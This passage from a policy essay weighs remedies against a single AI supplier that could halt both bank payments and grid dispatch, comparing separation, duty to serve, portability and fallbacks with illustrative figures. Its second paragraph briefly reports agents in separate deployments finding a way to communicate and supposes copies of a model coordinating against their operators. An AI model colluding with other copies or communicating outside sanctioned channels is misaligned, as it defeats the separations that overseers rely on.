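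Institutions that rely on the same model are also exposed to the same mistakes. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, imagine hospitals everywhere relying on one flawed model to diagnose patients. The errors could be catastrophic in a pandemic if no other firm could provide a replacement.

Separate deployments may not stay separate if the agents find a way to communicate, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. Copies of one model might also coordinate without exchanging messages. Limits on permissions are therefore probably more dependable than limits on memory. A copy with no means of slowing payments can't slow them to help the copy at the grid, regardless of its information or goals.

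Separating companies does not protect against a state with authority over all of them. Buying from a second country may not help much either. *Technological Chokepoints* (Sim, Smith and Kakkad, 2026) points out that American security policy has at times shaped Dutch decisions about exporting ASML's chip-making machines, even though no other company makes the most advanced ones. A European AI company that depends on American chips or cloud services could be in a similar position.

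Separation can make extortion worse where losing either service would stop all trade, because two separate suppliers may extract more in total than one. A regulator should therefore compare the loss from losing both services with the sum of the losses from losing each one alone before it orders a split.

### What separation costs

Atkinson and Portuese (2023) argue in *Platforms Are the New Organizational Paradigm* that digital platforms naturally concentrate in one or two firms, and that limiting them would impose large and lasting costs on consumers. Their argument applies fairly well to AI, because a supplier can spread the expense of building a model over many sectors, and what it learns in one may improve its service in another. For example, card payment data might help a model forecast how much electricity shops will use that evening.

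The regulation of American telephone companies provides some evidence about these costs. In 1971, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) let most of the larger companies process data only through a subsidiary with its own accounts, managers, staff and equipment. Khan reports that by 1986 the FCC had concluded that a later version of its rules had imposed "significant costs on the public in decreased efficiency and innovation". It decided to let the companies combine the two businesses if they gave competitors equal access to their networks. Narechania and Sitaraman, by contrast, credit separation and equal-access rules with helping internet applications grow. Computing was changing so fast in those years that it's hard to isolate the effect of either policy.

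A narrower separation would preserve some of the gains from integration. The grid operator could buy hourly totals of card payments from the banks, which would improve its forecasts without giving anyone the power to stop both services. One developer could also serve both sectors through separate deployments and keep most of its economies of scale, but it could still threaten to stop both services.

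Separation might also reduce investment in safety. Suppose it costs 12 million a year to test an AI system to the standard that essential services need. One company serving both sectors pays this once. If two companies serve them instead, each must pay the full amount from half the revenue and may be tempted to test less. This seems to me the most serious objection to separation by ownership, because weakening the threat would be of little benefit if both systems failed more often.

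Regulators could limit the cost of separation by paying for one set of tests on a shared model and giving the results to every company that uses it. A dominant supplier may also have less reason to spend on safety than its size suggests, since Narechania and Sitaraman argue that a firm without real competitors can neglect accuracy and still keep its customers. A second, independent system is also a safety measure, because a fault in one system is less likely to stop both services. The FCC made a similar choice in 1971, when telephone companies wanted to sell their spare computing capacity but the agency wanted backup equipment to be free for emergencies.

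The lines between sectors are also hard to draw. In its first rules, the FCC distinguished carrying messages from processing data, but it soon encountered services that did both. In 1980, it replaced that distinction with one between basic transmission and everything built on top of it. A general-purpose AI system is harder to classify because the same model can do almost any office task. A system that sends out an electricity company's bills, for example, is working in both energy and payments.

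A regulator could avoid much of this problem by setting the boundary according to who can interrupt a service. For example, the rule could bar anyone who can halt payments between banks from also being able to halt grid dispatch. It would not affect the billing system, since a billing failure would stop neither. Khan expects regulators to revise such boundaries as they learn. Narechania and Sitaraman add that separation is easier to enforce than rules about conduct, because a regulator only has to check whether a firm is in a forbidden business. That advantage applies mainly to separation by ownership, because enforcing separation by deployment requires someone to inspect permissions and data flows every time the system changes.

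If regulators wait for better information about a new industry, it may be powerful enough to block them by the time they understand it. But imposing separation too early could split services that nobody would have used as leverage. Khan's cases suggest that governments should review separation rules regularly and drop those that markets have made unnecessary.

### Other remedies on the same tests

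A duty to serve would require an AI company to supply every customer on equal terms. American courts developed a version of it for railway bridges and tunnels in the early twentieth century, and *Essential Platforms* argues for reviving it for digital platforms. Under the courts' test, a monopolist must share a facility that competitors can't reasonably duplicate, if sharing is feasible. But Khan found that no plaintiff had won a final judgment under this test since the Supreme Court expressed scepticism about it in 2004. The courts' version also protects only the monopolist's competitors, and banks and grid operators don't compete with their AI suppliers.

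Other American rules on refusing to deal are not much better suited to linkage. Slawson's *Monopolization in Generative AI Market* describes a test from a case against Facebook, which requires that the refusal sacrifice short-term profit for an anticompetitive end. A company that cut off banks to change a grid rule would be sacrificing profit, but not to exclude a rival. European law goes further and forbids dominant companies from imposing unrelated obligations on customers, which was one basis for the Bulgarian gas case. Even that rule is hard to apply when the company makes its demand of a government that isn't its customer.

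A new law could fill the gap by forbidding a supplier to withdraw an essential service over an unrelated dispute. In the country with one emergency team, the law would leave the joint loss at 20 million but make the threat less believable. It would need an exception for unsafe models, which a company could abuse by reporting a safety problem when it wants to withdraw service over a dispute.

Using several vendors for each function reduces the loss a vendor can cause by leaving. Suppose companies A and B each handle part of both payments and dispatch. If A leaves, B can take over one service at a cost of 1 million while the emergency team covers the other for 3 million, so A can threaten a loss of only 4 million. However, two companies now see the records of both sectors.

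Portability, the ability to move data and settings to another supplier, shortens a cut-off. If the loss of 20 million builds up evenly over ten weeks, a country that can move both services in four weeks loses 8 million. Moving may be difficult in practice. Sim and colleagues report that fewer than 1 per cent of British cloud customers switch provider each year, and warn that common standards do little about dependence built into a customer's software. Switching models is easier because services such as OpenRouter and Amazon's Bedrock offer many models through one interface, but a customer that relies on such a service adds a new point of failure.

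Fallbacks protect against the widest range of suppliers. A second emergency team would cut the joint loss to 6 million no matter who stopped the services, if regular exit drills kept its skills fresh. A country could also keep an open-weight model, whose trained weights anyone can download, on its own servers. Sim and colleagues note that developers can't take back these models after release, and that Singapore has already adapted Chinese and American ones to regional languages. If a stored model did each job slightly worse, losing the country 2 million per service, the joint loss would fall to 4 million. Narechania and Sitaraman caution that open models still depend on a few chip makers and cloud providers, so this fallback needs hardware that the country already controls.

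The table compares the remedies using these invented figures, in millions.

| Remedy | Most that one company can threaten | Most that a state over all suppliers can threaten | Who sees both sectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 20 | 20 | One company |
| **Separate owners** | 3 | 20 | No company |
| **Duty to serve** | 20, but less believable | 20 | One company |
| **Several vendors** | 4 | 20 | Two companies |
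| **Portability** | 8 | 20 | One company |
| **Second emergency team** | 6 | 6 | One company |
| **Stored open-weight model** | 4 | 4 | One company |

Separate ownership works best against a company acting alone, as long as the other company's service is running. Only the fallbacks offer any protection against the state. They also avoid the danger of splitting suppliers in essential sectors, because they reduce what is at stake instead of changing who bargains over it. But they still let one company read both sectors' records, which a government could address by separating the deployments as well.

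Separation and a duty to serve also work better together. A company confined to one sector can still refuse customers or charge some of them prices they can't afford. Most of Khan's precedents therefore combined the two. When the American telephone monopoly AT&T gave up its local networks in the 1980s, those networks had to offer other long-distance companies access "equal in type, quality, and price" to AT&T's own.

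### What governments and others have proposed for AI

For AI, structural separation is still mostly a proposal, and the best-known plans divide the layers of the supply chain. They follow Khan's reasoning about digital platforms, which often compete with the businesses that depend on them. Narechania and Sitaraman would separate cloud computing from the models and applications that run on it, but leave chips and cloud together for now. The AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* suggests several options, including barring cloud companies from the market for models and chip designers from investing in AI developers. Slawson proposes laws requiring suppliers of computing power to sell it without favouring their own AI businesses.

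Separating the layers would stop one company from controlling both the cloud and the model. But a company that sold only models could still run both payments and dispatch, and an independent cloud provider could still host both. To prevent a company from threatening to interrupt both at once, a rule would have to limit the combination of essential functions that any one company could interrupt, whatever layer it worked at.

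Two European laws already in force support portability and fallbacks, but neither stops one AI company from serving both banks and the power grid. The Digital Operational Resilience Act requires financial firms to consider their dependence on individual technology suppliers and to prepare exit plans for services that support critical functions. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud providers to help customers switch and, as adopted, bans switching charges from January 2027.

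A government can act sooner as a buyer. Narechania and Sitaraman cite a draft White House memorandum from 2023 that advised American agencies buying AI to promote interoperability and avoid lock-in to one vendor. A country with a publicly owned grid operator could go further without a new law by refusing bids from any company that can already stop its payments.
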